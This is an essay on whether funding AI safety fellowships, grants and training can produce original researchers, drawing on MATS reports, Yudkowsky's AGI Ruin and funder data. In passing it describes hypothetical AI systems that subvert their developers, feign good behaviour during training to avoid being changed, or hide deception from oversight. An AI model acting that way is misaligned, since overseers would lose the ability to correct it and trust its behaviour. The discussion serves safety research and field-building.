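# Can Funding Produce Original AI Safety Researchers?

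## How AI safety research is funded and how people enter it

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Its technical side includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the intended goals), interpretability (working out what a model is computing by examining its internals) and evaluations of what a system can and will do. Its governance side covers the laws, standards and institutions around the technology. Philanthropic foundations supply much of the field's money and spend part of it on courses, fellowships, grants and salaries for newcomers. They hope that some of these newcomers will start new lines of research as well as extend existing ones. People in the field disagree about whether funding can make that happen.

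Many AI safety researchers call the field pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and describes a field whose members do not yet agree on what its problems are or what would count as solving them. A researcher replying to Steiner's essay *How to turn money into AI safety?* (around 2021) explained what this means for funders. According to the reply, nobody can write the textbook because nobody knows what should go in it, and the people who run training programmes cannot be sure which skills matter. Existing organisations have little room for newcomers because they do not understand the problem well enough to divide it into parts that people could work on in parallel.

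The description fits some parts of the field better than others. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS, the largest AI safety research fellowship, reported that safety teams at the big AI companies had a large backlog of experiments they wanted to run. Those teams had plenty of work to give a new colleague, even if they had doubts about the field's foundations.

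### What the money might buy

Funding people may produce more researchers, more competent ones, or ones who open new research directions. A research direction, or agenda, is a question and an approach to answering it that can occupy several people for years. An original researcher is someone who opens a direction that others take up.

One example of a direction is AI control, the study of how developers can safely get useful work out of an AI system even if the system is trying to subvert them. Coefficient Giving, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), credits the non-profit Redwood Research with pioneering it. Someone who now tries one of Redwood's methods on a different kind of task may do excellent and badly needed work, but they are extending a direction that Redwood opened.

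A funder can count the people it supports immediately, and can judge their competence within a year or two from their papers and whether they are hired. It can tell whether someone has started a new research direction only after other researchers have taken it up. A programme can therefore report rising numbers for years before anyone knows whether it has produced an original researcher.

MATS has its own vocabulary for kinds of researcher, and much of the debate uses it. From 31 interviews with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others, yams and colleagues drew three types:

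- Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments, and who choose experiments by their own theoretical picture of the problem. The examples are Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner.
- Iterators are strong experimenters who build tight feedback loops and get through many experiments quickly. Ethan Perez is the central example, and the report adds Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks.
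- Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most as managers and communicators. The report names no individuals here, though its authors put most staff of field-building organisations in this group, MATS's own included. (Field-building is spending or work meant to increase the number or quality of people in a field.)

The term "Connector" overlaps with "original researcher" but does not match it exactly. Olah is listed as an Iterator, yet he did as much as anyone to start mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, which many teams now work on. MATS warns that its types are loose and that people's abilities converge with experience. In a later report, based on 23 interviews at the end of 2025, MATS Research used "Connector" more narrowly, for people who create entirely new research paradigms, which is much closer to the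 original researcher defined above.

### The usual route in

A software engineer with a mathematics degree who wants to work on AI risks would probably start with an introductory course, perhaps from BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation in 2022. Philanthropy pays for most of this training. In 2025, Coefficient Giving granted BlueDot $25.6m over three years, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of the field's donors.

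A newcomer might next attend a technical bootcamp such as the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want technical safety jobs. According to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, the same funder, under its former name Open Philanthropy, gave ARENA £845,790 (about $1m) in January 2025. Such courses and bootcamps take weeks.

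Then she applies for a fellowship, a paid programme of about three months in which newcomers do research, usually under a mentor. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS pairs each fellow with an established researcher, and in 2024 its research phase lasted ten weeks. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy have donated to its programmes. The fellowship gives her both research experience and a reference. Employers told MATS Research that working directly with a candidate, or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, gives them far better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications.

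After a fellowship, a researcher may take a job at an AI company, which pays her from its own revenue or investment, at a government institute, or at a non-profit funded by grants. FAR.AI, one such non-profit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its backers in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

A doctorate takes several years, and the money usually comes through a university or from grants to the supervising professor. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recently paused its dedicated fellowship for PhD students and is taking no applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme.

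Her other choice is to work independently on a grant. For years, independent researchers usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pooled donations and specialised in small, early and speculative projects. According to EA Funds, its parent organisation, the LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35m in all. The average grant was roughly $42,000. BlueDot now offers career transition grants of up to $200,000, generally starting at $20,000, and decides in 12 days on average. Coefficient Giving handed its own programme for career changers to BlueDot in September 2026. Independent researchers soon have to raise funds again, because one-off or one-year grants are the rule in academia and philanthropy, as *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* notes.

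### How many people, and how much money

Any count of the field depends on guesses about how many people at each organisation work on safety. A 2025 tally of organisations found about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The 2025 figure is probably low, since it missed people at universities and elsewhere who do safety research under another label. A Bloomberg opinion column by Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave a smaller estimate, suggesting that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. By either estimate, the field is tiny compared with the industry it studies and small compared with its own intake, since perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete a fellowship in 2026 alone.

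Spending on AI safety has grown faster than the number of people working on it. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that spending was about $9m in 2017, and that the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct giving to where it does most good, spent about $40m in 2019. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168m to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expects to pass $1bn in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025. The number of technical workers grew by about a fifth a year between 2010 and 2025.

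The table gives Manifund's estimates for some of the main donors. Many are best guesses based on public information, and the 2026 column includes both completed rounds and plans.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How applicants reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mostly its own search, with open calls on set themes |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | No route for safety applicants |
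| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Its own search and occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Mostly its own search |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Open applications |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m | Open applications |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $11m | Open applications |
| LTFF, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Open applications |

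Manifund's figures total about $570m for 2025 and $1.85bn for 2026, including smaller donors that the table omits. Some money appears twice in these totals because funders give to one another. Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is lower than the table's because Manifund included all public grants from two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

The last column matters to the software engineer because only six of the funders take general applications. Together, those six expect to give about $140m in 2026, or about 8% of the total. The largest donors mostly look for grantees themselves, and they find people who are already visible.

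The money also comes from few donors. Coefficient Giving draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, though it directed over $200m from other donors across all its causes in 2025. It was called Open Philanthropy until that year, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* attributes the change to the growing number of donors it works with. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 as a way for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to give away money. It asks part-time recommenders to divide the money, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86% of its 2025 round went to AI. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder and supplied $29m of the $63m in the main round, so even the best-known alternative to Coefficient now depends partly on the same donor. Longview advises wealthy people on their giving, and most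 of the money it directs is given by them on its recommendation.

Manifund's table leaves out government funding and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Britain's AI Security Institute employs researchers directly and had about 75 staff in the 2025 tally. It also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27m whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5m each for a year's work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Some AI companies now support outside work as well. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250m over five years.

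Much more money may come from fortunes made in AI. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130m in grants for "AI resilience", which covers model safety as well as biological and cyber defence. It had not published a list of recipients by 1 November. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add between $37bn and $100bn a year to what donors intend to give, across all causes. Coefficient Giving is planning for such an increase but calls its size and timing unclear. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that the large donors of 2026, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time.

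### What people have thought was scarce

Opinion on what holds the field back has changed several times since 2019. Around 2021, the common view was that there was more money than people able to use it. *Is effective altruism growing?* called this a funding "overhang" and attributed the overhang's growth to high returns on donors' assets and the creation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become major donors.

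In an essay from the same period, Steiner tried to identify the bottleneck. He thought there were enough talented people, so he looked at training, research groups and vetting. A new hire needs supervision from someone with know-how, which limits how fast an organisation can grow. A new organisation needs credentials, past work and a reputation before a careful funder will back it, and its founders can usually get those only inside an existing organisation. New organisations therefore grow out of existing ones, at a pace that extra money does little to change. Funders also lacked the staff to assess applicants without such credentials. Steiner thought funders could back good projects they were missing if an assessor could talk with each applicant at length every day for a week, instead of interviewing them for an hour. He recommended paying for course materials, expanding two- to five-year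 training posts at research organisations, and getting people with a reputation to found new groups.

The people who replied disagreed about what a large sum would do to a field this unsettled. One researcher accepted the plan at small scale but expected it to break down as the sums grew, because funders who don't know what good work looks like would mostly end up rewarding people for looking good to them. Another thought scarce money made this problem worse, because applicants learn from each rejection to imitate whatever the funders seem to like. A third proposed taking advantage of the confusion by paying many people to explore different directions without a common textbook or supervisor. Nobody had data to settle the dispute, which depends on whether applicants change their work more to please funders when they hope for a large grant or when they fear getting none. It was still unresolved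 when the money disappeared.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. By July 2023, grantmakers were telling researchers that the old situation had reversed and funds now had more promising applicants than they could pay for. The evidence was mostly word of mouth, plus one oversubscribed grant round and a shortfall at the LTFF. People concluded that grants for training juniors and recruiting newcomers made much less sense than before, since the field could not pay the people it already had.

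Yet the shortage was uneven. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3m, while the LTFF made 135 averaging about $38,000. An individual asking for a modest sum therefore depended on a small fund with part-time staff, and could go unfunded while the largest donor still had money. Some who discussed the reversal thought Open Philanthropy was limited mainly by a lack of qualified grantmakers rather than money. Others pointed out that it had publicly raised its bar for funding, as an organisation would if money were short.

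By 2026 established groups had plenty of money again, and people disagreed about what now limited the field. Employers told MATS Research that they lacked senior researchers to supervise juniors. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that the main shortage is of people to assess and make grants. A Coefficient Giving staff member who replied to it conceded that some good organisations are short of money while they wait for an assessment that nobody has time to make. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out.

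EA Funds thinks the field is short of organisations, because it has plenty of support for finding and developing people but much less for starting the groups that could employ them. It closed the LTFF in August 2026 after the fund's managers decided to step back, a decision they explained in *Closing the LTFF*, and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1m. The new fund will mostly make grants below $150,000, because EA Funds thinks more people would try to found organisations if early funding were quick and reliable. It expects most of these grants to achieve little or nothing, and an occasional large success to make up for the rest.

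## The view that money cannot buy original researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that money can buy the occasional large success that EA Funds hopes for. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had worked on the dangers of AI for two decades when he gave his reasons in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points on why he thinks advanced AI is on course to kill everyone.

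Most of the list is about the technology, and Yudkowsky's view of funding follows from those points. Scientists usually try an idea, watch it fail and try again. Yudkowsky thinks that the developers of an AI able to overpower humanity will get only one try at aligning it, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Researchers must therefore foresee the problems, with no textbook or senior authority to correct them. He thinks an ordinary scientific education doesn't prepare people for this.

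Points 38 to 41 apply the same thinking to people and money, in five steps:

1. To contribute to the core of the problem, a researcher must be able to notice its lethal difficulties without anyone pointing them out.
2. Yudkowsky does not know how to train this ability into others.
3. Brilliant work in a field with quick, clear feedback does not show that someone has it.
4. Funders cannot tell good alignment research from bad, and neither can most of the people they might fund.
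5. A billion dollars would therefore yield mostly noise, which would hide the little progress that people were making elsewhere.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Even if funders could neither train original researchers nor identify them by their record, they could still pay many people and keep whatever worked, unless nobody could tell what worked.

### Noticing the problems unprompted

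Yudkowsky writes that reading his list and agreeing with it cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher, because such a researcher must be able to write it from scratch. He thinks that finding and fixing the mistakes the list must contain takes the same ability. Since nobody else had published anything like it, he concludes that only one person can write such a list.

The silence is weak evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz (2022), a writer who shares most of Yudkowsky's pessimism, replied in *On A List of Lethalities* that few people in the field have written enough to be able to produce such a document, however well they understand the problem. Colleagues would have reacted with hostility to an unknown author who ranted at them in the same tone. Yudkowsky took years to write the list and then published a version he was unhappy with. If ten other people understood the problem well enough, and each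 had a one in twenty chance of writing it up in this form, the chance that none of them would do so is about 60%.

People who replied to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong offered simpler explanations. One thought that several researchers, including Paul Christiano, could have written the list but had better things to do. Another had learned little from it. A third had argued in 2004 against MIRI's plan to build a safe AI, had been more pessimistic than Yudkowsky until recently, and had made their own list of risks. One reader cited Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. That reader thought that such people had been speculating about the far future, and that planning to do something about it took an extra step. Noticing the danger unprompted may therefore be less rare than treating it as a problem to work on.

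The criterion also makes originality hard to separate from agreement with Yudkowsky. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) opens by accepting that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that catastrophically risky systems could come soon. He still rejects other parts of the argument, and MATS cites him as an example of a Connector. On LessWrong, one reader called the list fundamentally misguided and advised new researchers not to spend long absorbing it. Another, a researcher who had worked in industry and academia, described many of its points as guesses about a technology nobody has seen, and said they contradicted guesses he trusted more. However able these people were, they would not have written Yudkowsky's list, because they think parts of it are wrong.

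AI control, a research direction that Redwood Research opened, shows how far Yudkowsky's standard can differ from the usual one. Other researchers have taken it up, so it is original by the usual standard. But control often uses one AI system to check another's work, and Yudkowsky argues that such schemes stop working once the systems are capable enough to coordinate with each other. Control researchers mostly have earlier and weaker systems in mind. Yudkowsky could grant that their work is new and still think it does nothing about the problem that matters.

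Researchers can also build on the foundations of a subject without being able to find them. Many twentieth-century physicists could not have derived quantum mechanics or general relativity, yet they did useful and sometimes highly original work once those theories existed. A test that only the founder of a subject can pass would have excluded them all.

### Whether anyone else has added to the list

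The sceptical view would look much weaker if other people had found important difficulties that Yudkowsky had missed. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, may describe one. It appears in AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI*. Training is a search for a model that scores well, and the paper describes how that model may itself search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal that developers rewarded. If the model understood that it was in training, it might behave well temporarily so that nobody changed it.

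"Risks from Learned Optimization" gave the field the terms "mesa-optimiser", for a trained model that runs a search of its own, and "inner alignment", for the problem of getting that model's goal to match the intended one. The readers who argued with Yudkowsky used both terms without explaining them. The paper opened a direction, as defined in the previous section.

One sympathetic reader doubted that the paper would satisfy Yudkowsky. The reader admired it but remembered it as "prompted" rather than written from scratch, and imagined that Yudkowsky saw it as his older idea of "demons" in publishable form. That may be a fair judgement about who thought of the idea first. But requiring unprompted work is a nearly impossible test of ability, since anyone who joins a field after its founder has probably read the founder. The same reader also doubted that Yudkowsky's claim to have needed no prompting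 fitted his autobiographical essays.

In the same discussion, a researcher listed five more dangers off the top of their head. One came from Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. An interpretability tool therefore cannot check every possible model for good behaviour, although it might find something in a particular model's mechanism that guarantees it. Another was that developers could not verify a model's safety without access to its training process, however good their tools for looking inside it, because a deceptive model might have steered its own training to hide the deception in encrypted form.

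Yudkowsky urged the researcher to turn the five difficulties into a longer post, but added that he had been trying to list more central ones. He thereby retreated from claiming that nobody else can add to the list to claiming only that nobody else can add the most central points. Another reader answered that people probably disagree about which difficulties are central. Until they agree or experiments settle the matter, Yudkowsky can call any new contribution peripheral, and a funder cannot independently check whether he is right.

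### The attempt to train a successor

Yudkowsky writes that the ability is opaque to him, but he does not say that nobody could teach it. He suspects that it involves a "security mindset" (the habit of asking how a system could fail or how an attacker could break it), a refusal to follow scripts, and a tolerance for chaos in the field.

His evidence comes from his own experience. He knew that he lacked the physical stamina to be a star researcher, so he "tried really really hard" to replace himself before his health got worse, and by his own account he failed. *AGI Ruin* does not describe whom he and MIRI recruited, how they trained them or how far the recruits got. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the ability is hard to teach, MIRI taught it badly, or its recruits became good researchers who disagreed with him. His failure is worth taking seriously because few people have tried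 harder or had more reason to succeed, but it is only one person's attempt, and he judged it by his own standard.

Mowshowitz thought the training should not be that hard, at least compared with the problem its graduates would then have to solve. He had once had no security mindset, and said Yudkowsky's examples had given him a substantial amount of it over the years. Many people in computer security have it too, and some have presumably thought about how to teach it. To him, teaching it looked like a problem few people had seriously tried to solve.

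His own case supports only part of this. He had learned to see flaws in other people's plans, but said he had never been fully in the game of alignment research, and a person can become a good critic without opening a research direction. His case does show that a person can learn part of the ability Yudkowsky describes from someone else's examples. Mentors hope to teach research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions are worth pursuing, in roughly the same way.

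Yudkowsky's standard also excludes most recruits, because he finds it hard to expect real alignment work from people who waited for someone else to persuade them. Yet several readers credited his writing with changing the course of their lives, and one told him that he had done an amazing job of building the field. If being persuaded disqualifies people, then every course, fellowship and essay that brings newcomers in, including Yudkowsky's own essays, will select people who cannot do the work. He offers no evidence for this strong claim, and a student who needed persuading to take up a subject may still see what to do next without help.

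Another reader doubted that originality belongs to individuals at all. The reader said that new work in an unsettled subject comes out of intellectual "scenes", and that the Manhattan Project was a rare one that also had a security mindset. In the reader's view, a rich patron could once support such a scene, but capable people now have so many well-paid alternatives that even very wealthy donors struggle to support one. The reader was as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, but for a reason that allows money to have some effect.

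### Brilliant people from other fields

Yudkowsky argues that paying $5m each to "legible geniuses", whose achievements anyone can see, would not produce great alignment work. He thinks they may depend on the quick feedback that made their success easy to verify. They also chose a field where their talent would show, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. Whatever alignment requires is rare, so any given genius probably lacks it.

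He then concedes that highly talented people have a better chance of making a core contribution than a random stranger, especially if they are still in their 20s, genuinely interested and have done the reading. This implies that visible talent can help a funder find people whose chance of success is high enough to justify the cost, even if each of them will probably fail.

He goes further in point 43, where he says that in a world that survives, half of the people entering string theory would have moved into AI alignment and made real progress. String theorists have hardly any experimental feedback, so the example fits his distinction between kinds of field. But it also suggests that a large group of strong young theorists, whom any university could identify, would include people who could do the work. He seems to object mainly to hiring established stars for large sums, and much less to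 attracting talented people while they are choosing what to work on.

Mowshowitz defended paying one person a large sum on different grounds. The $5m that would pay one genius could instead pay 25 people $200,000 each, but he thought that the 25 might do more harm than good, because much of what people call safety research makes AI more capable. A funder could talk at length with a single genius, before and after paying, to make sure they understood the problem well enough to do no harm. He also saw a risk that brilliant newcomers would find ways to make AI more powerful, and did not know which consideration was stronger.

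### The buyer who cannot judge

The argument about recognising good work is older than alignment research and applies more widely. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made it in two 2020 essays, *What Money Cannot Buy* and *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. He observed that Jeff Bezos, then the richest man in the world, could not buy a cure for cancer. Someone may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure within five years, but thousands of others claim to know, and Bezos cannot tell who is right. Many of the others sincerely believe their own claims, so a test of honesty would not expose them.

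Louis XV of France was in this position when he died of smallpox in 1774. A few dairy farmers already knew that people who had caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, did not catch smallpox. Suppose a king offers a fortune for protection and 1,000 people come forward, one of whom knows about cowpox. His courtiers interview them all, and they pass a genuine expert nine times in ten and a pretender only one time in ten. About 100 pretenders get through, so a person who passes has less than a 1% chance of being the expert. If the king then doubles the reward and another 1,000 pretenders arrive, that chance halves, so the extra money makes the expert harder to find.

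The king could do much better without learning any medicine. Suppose that a third of unprotected people catch smallpox in an epidemic. He gives each remedy to 20 volunteers and waits. A useless remedy would leave all 20 healthy about once in 3,300 trials, so he should expect fewer than one of the 1,000 pretenders to pass by luck, while the cowpox group would come through unharmed. The interviews failed because the courtiers had to judge explanations. In the trial the king only has to count sick people. (He would still need advisers who knew how to run a fair trial, which takes some expertise of its own.)

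A buyer can sometimes check expertise even more directly. A colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him, and a friend claims she can tell them apart. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks her whether he did. If she is bluffing, she has less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, he is sure that she can tell the balls apart, though he has no idea how.

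Both methods work because the buyer knows what to ask and sees the answer soon. Yudkowsky thinks alignment meets neither condition. The result that matters would come from a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and he expects many problems to stay hidden in weaker systems. He accepts that researchers could deliberately produce some of these problems early and study them, but he doubts that they would foresee all the dangerous ones or that their solutions would still work in the more powerful system.

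How well funders can judge safety research therefore depends on a technical dispute. One researcher who answered Yudkowsky agreed that nobody can experiment freely with dangerous systems, but thought people could still learn from experiments in easier settings. Others proposed raising the stakes gradually and using each generation of AI to help supervise the next. If they are right, a funder can test much safety research roughly as the king tested remedies. For example, it could plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether a new interpretability method finds it. If Yudkowsky is right, a method could pass every such test and still fail on a dangerous system.

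Original work is harder to judge on either view. A test with a planted goal suits a researcher who is improving a known method for a known problem, but someone who proposes a new problem is asking the funder to accept a question that no existing test covers. The funder can ask respected researchers for their opinion, but in a field without agreed foundations, deciding whom to respect raises the same difficulty. Hiring more grantmakers, which some people in the field now think is the most urgent need, would clear a backlog of applications but would not make original work easier to judge.

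### A billion dollars of noise

Finally, Yudkowsky writes that almost everyone in the field works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success. As long as such papers bring in funding, he argues, researchers have little reason to take on a harder problem at which they will probably fail. More money on the same terms would then produce more of the same papers.

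This could be true without the money doing any harm. A funder may be delighted if 99 grants in 100 achieve nothing and the other one opens an important direction. The weak papers would obscure progress only if readers had too little attention, or judged papers too poorly, to notice the good one. Yudkowsky asserts that the field cannot recognise real progress, but he gives no example of a valuable contribution that researchers overlooked because there was too much else to read. Mowshowitz went further, and thought that growing the field was quite likely to do active harm unless it brought in people who understood the difficulty or who would try to slow AI down.

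The billion dollars was a figure of speech in 2022. Manifund's estimates for 2026 total $1.85bn, so the field is now running something close to a real test of whether money can buy original researchers.

Yudkowsky had slightly more hope for paying people after they had done good work. He suggested splitting a grant's two jobs between different funders. One would credibly promise large sums to anyone who had already produced good work, and others would put up money in advance for people they expected to produce it. On LessWrong, a reader from the prediction-market company Manifold Markets wanted to build this system and call it Manifund. The early backers would take a share of any later reward, as investors do, so they would have a reason to look for talent the large funder could not see. The large funder would only have to judge finished work.

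Mowshowitz thought that honest attempts at the hardest problems would usually fail and earn nothing. A $5m reward with a 1% chance of success is worth $50,000 on average, which is poor pay for several years of work, so a researcher who wants a safer income will choose an easier problem. Rewarding serious failures would help, but someone would have to tell them apart from unserious ones. The scheme also needs a judge who can recognise success, and by Yudkowsky's account the field has none. Paying after the work is done would give a judge more evidence, but the field would still have to find one. This may be why Yudkowsky described his hope as not significant.

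### What would count against the view

Sceptics expect money to produce more fellows, papers and jobs, so growth in these would not count against their view. Testing it requires evidence on whether people can learn to open new research directions and whether anyone can recognise good work when it appears.

The strongest evidence against the claim that the ability to do original research cannot be taught would be a series of people who entered the field through persuasion and training, and then found serious difficulties that neither their mentors nor Yudkowsky had listed. One such person might have succeeded without that help. But if the same programme regularly produced such people, at a higher rate than among similar applicants it turned away, that would be hard to explain unless the ability could be taught.

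Recognition is easier to study. Funders could record which applicants they expect to open new directions, then check years later whether other researchers took up those applicants' ideas. Uptake alone would not persuade Yudkowsky, since he thinks the whole field may be following the wrong ideas. The evidence would be stronger if researchers who disagree about how hard alignment is read the same work without knowing who wrote it and picked the same papers as important. Their agreement could not come from a shared doctrine, and it would mean a funder could hire people able to recognize important work.

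Evidence from the behavior of AI systems would be the hardest to dismiss. If someone predicted a new kind of failure that others thought unimportant, and more capable models later failed in that way, the prediction would count as a discovery whether or not Yudkowsky had considered it central.

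## The view that mentored programmes develop researchers, up to the supply of mentors

People who run training programmes share one of Yudkowsky's doubts. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that he had read a lot about building research taste but found no solid method for teaching it. He still thinks people acquire it by coming up with hypotheses, testing them and seeing whether they were any good, and that with enough attempts they get better at guessing what will work.

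A mentor is supposed to help people learn more from those attempts. Haimes compared the process to a doctorate, in which someone who knows how to do research watches a student do it many times, gives pointers and corrects bad habits. Kidd agreed. On this view research skill is largely tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to explain it fully. An experienced researcher may see at once that an experiment will give an ambiguous result, yet have no general rule for spotting such experiments. Yudkowsky's inability to explain his own skill would then be weak evidence that nobody can learn it, since apprentices in many trades pick up skills their teachers cannot put into words.

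It is less clear whether apprenticeship also produces original researchers. A programme can easily arrange for someone to test 20 hypotheses within an existing research direction, but few people get to practise starting a new one.

### How each type develops

In their 2024 account, yams and colleagues are most optimistic about Iterators, the fast experimenters. A programme takes someone with proven technical ability, gives them a problem and a community, and soon has an arguably useful researcher. At first, the researcher may work on something simply because they have heard it is useful. As they run more experiments and discuss them with others, they start to predict results and choose their own follow-ups. Not all of them go on to lead teams, but employers get useful work from them throughout. MATS decided to favour Iterators when choosing fellows, partly because experienced ones often do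 well in roles meant for Connectors.

Connectors, who work from their own theoretical picture of the problem, take much longer to develop. They have to absorb several rival theories and then regularly defend their own ideas to people who know the subject. Those people are busy, and many work in places that newcomers cannot easily enter. Connectors may also have little to show for years. For them, yams and colleagues think MATS should work more like a residency than a bootcamp, and warn that judging them on short-term output holds them back.

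A researcher who commented on Kidd's later essay *AI safety undervalues founders* described such a residency. As an intern with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans in 2017, the commenter spent three months mostly thinking about AI safety and wrote a few blog posts. The commenter believes this led to deeper thinking later, though it is hard to say how much credit the internship deserves. The commenter is now a MATS mentor and looks for fellows who would be happy to do the same.

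MATS lasts only ten weeks. According to yams and colleagues, most people need years to develop the necessary skills, so the programme relies heavily on choosing applicants who are "90 percent of the way there". Kidd told Haimes that selection still matters more than training. He also said that MATS chooses the people it can move fastest into leading research, who are often not the ones it would change most. An applicant who is 90% of the way there might well have developed the remaining skills without MATS, so a programme that selects this way can have excellent alumni while adding little to what they would have done anyway. Kidd accepts this because people who soon lead research can supervise others.

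A fellowship also gives newcomers things they would struggle to find alone. Kidd thinks that people in the field's shared offices in Berkeley and London hear a lot that nobody publishes, sometimes because it would look bad in public. Halfway through the programme, each MATS fellow writes a research plan explaining which danger the work addresses and how it would help. MATS uses the plan to decide who can stay for an extension and whom to recommend to employers.

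Formal teaching seems to matter less than mentoring. Fellows rated MATS seminars lower when they were compulsory than later cohorts did when they were optional, and attendance at optional sessions fell as fellows became busier with research. The ratings measure how much fellows liked the seminars, which may differ from how much they learned, but they fit MATS's belief that the most valuable work happens between a fellow and a mentor.

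### From few supervisors to blocked juniors

If researchers learn mainly from other researchers, the number of good supervisors limits how many the field can train. Much of the evidence for a shortage of supervisors comes from interviews MATS Research held in late 2025, in which John Teichman asked hiring managers, research leads and funders whom they needed and why they struggled to hire. MATS Research chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, covered governance less thoroughly than technical work, and calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also runs a mentoring programme, so it has some interest in finding that mentors are scarce.

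The interviewees described how the shortage of mentors affects newcomers. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations that cannot train people therefore look for those who need little training, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute at once. They also become very afraid of hiring the wrong person, who would use up supervision they can't spare, so they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. One complaint about academic references was that every professor calls their students brilliant. A capable junior whom no trusted researcher has worked with may not find a job, even when a funder would pay the salary.

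*A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines (+ Interactive Visual!)* calls this situation "an employment marketplace failure", because people with the right skills cannot find roles in a field that should be growing fast.

Employers suggested several ways to choose candidates better. Some wanted to watch them for longer, because a three-month project often doesn't show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many people. Another suggestion was for mentors to write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering taste, speed, communication and independence. These changes would make it easier for employers to find the juniors who need the least help, but would not give anyone more time to supervise the rest.

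The supply of mentors is not always the limit. Some larger organisations had senior staff with room for more juniors but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount, so neither more mentors nor more donations would have helped. In their 2024 study, yams and colleagues set out to check whether the field mainly lacks research leaders, and found the claim only partly true. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than deep insight. Small organisations usually had plenty of ideas from their founders.

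### What extra money changes

Supervision limits how fast the number of senior researchers can grow. Suppose each senior researcher supervises *k* juniors at a time, training takes *T* years, and a share *p* of juniors become seniors who supervise others. Over *T* years, each senior produces *pk* new ones, so the number of seniors grows by a factor of 1 + *pk*. The annual growth factor is (1 + *pk*)^(1/*T*).

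In the winter 2024–25 programme, MATS expected the median fellow to share a mentor with two others, which suggests a *k* of 3. If training takes four years and one junior in three becomes a supervisor, 100 seniors become 200 after four years and 400 after eight, which is growth of 19% a year. The technical workforce has grown at close to that rate since 2010. The match is weak evidence, because the training time and the share who become supervisors are guesses and other values would fit as well, but the estimates are a reasonable starting point for comparing ways to spend money.

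| Change | Growth per year | Seniors after eight years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 400 |
| Twice as many stipends, same supervisors | 19% | 400 |
| 50 seniors arrive from other fields at the start | 19% | 600 |
| Half of juniors become supervisors, not a third | 26% | 625 |
| Training takes three years, not four | 26% | 635 |
| Each senior supervises six juniors, not three | 32% | 900 |

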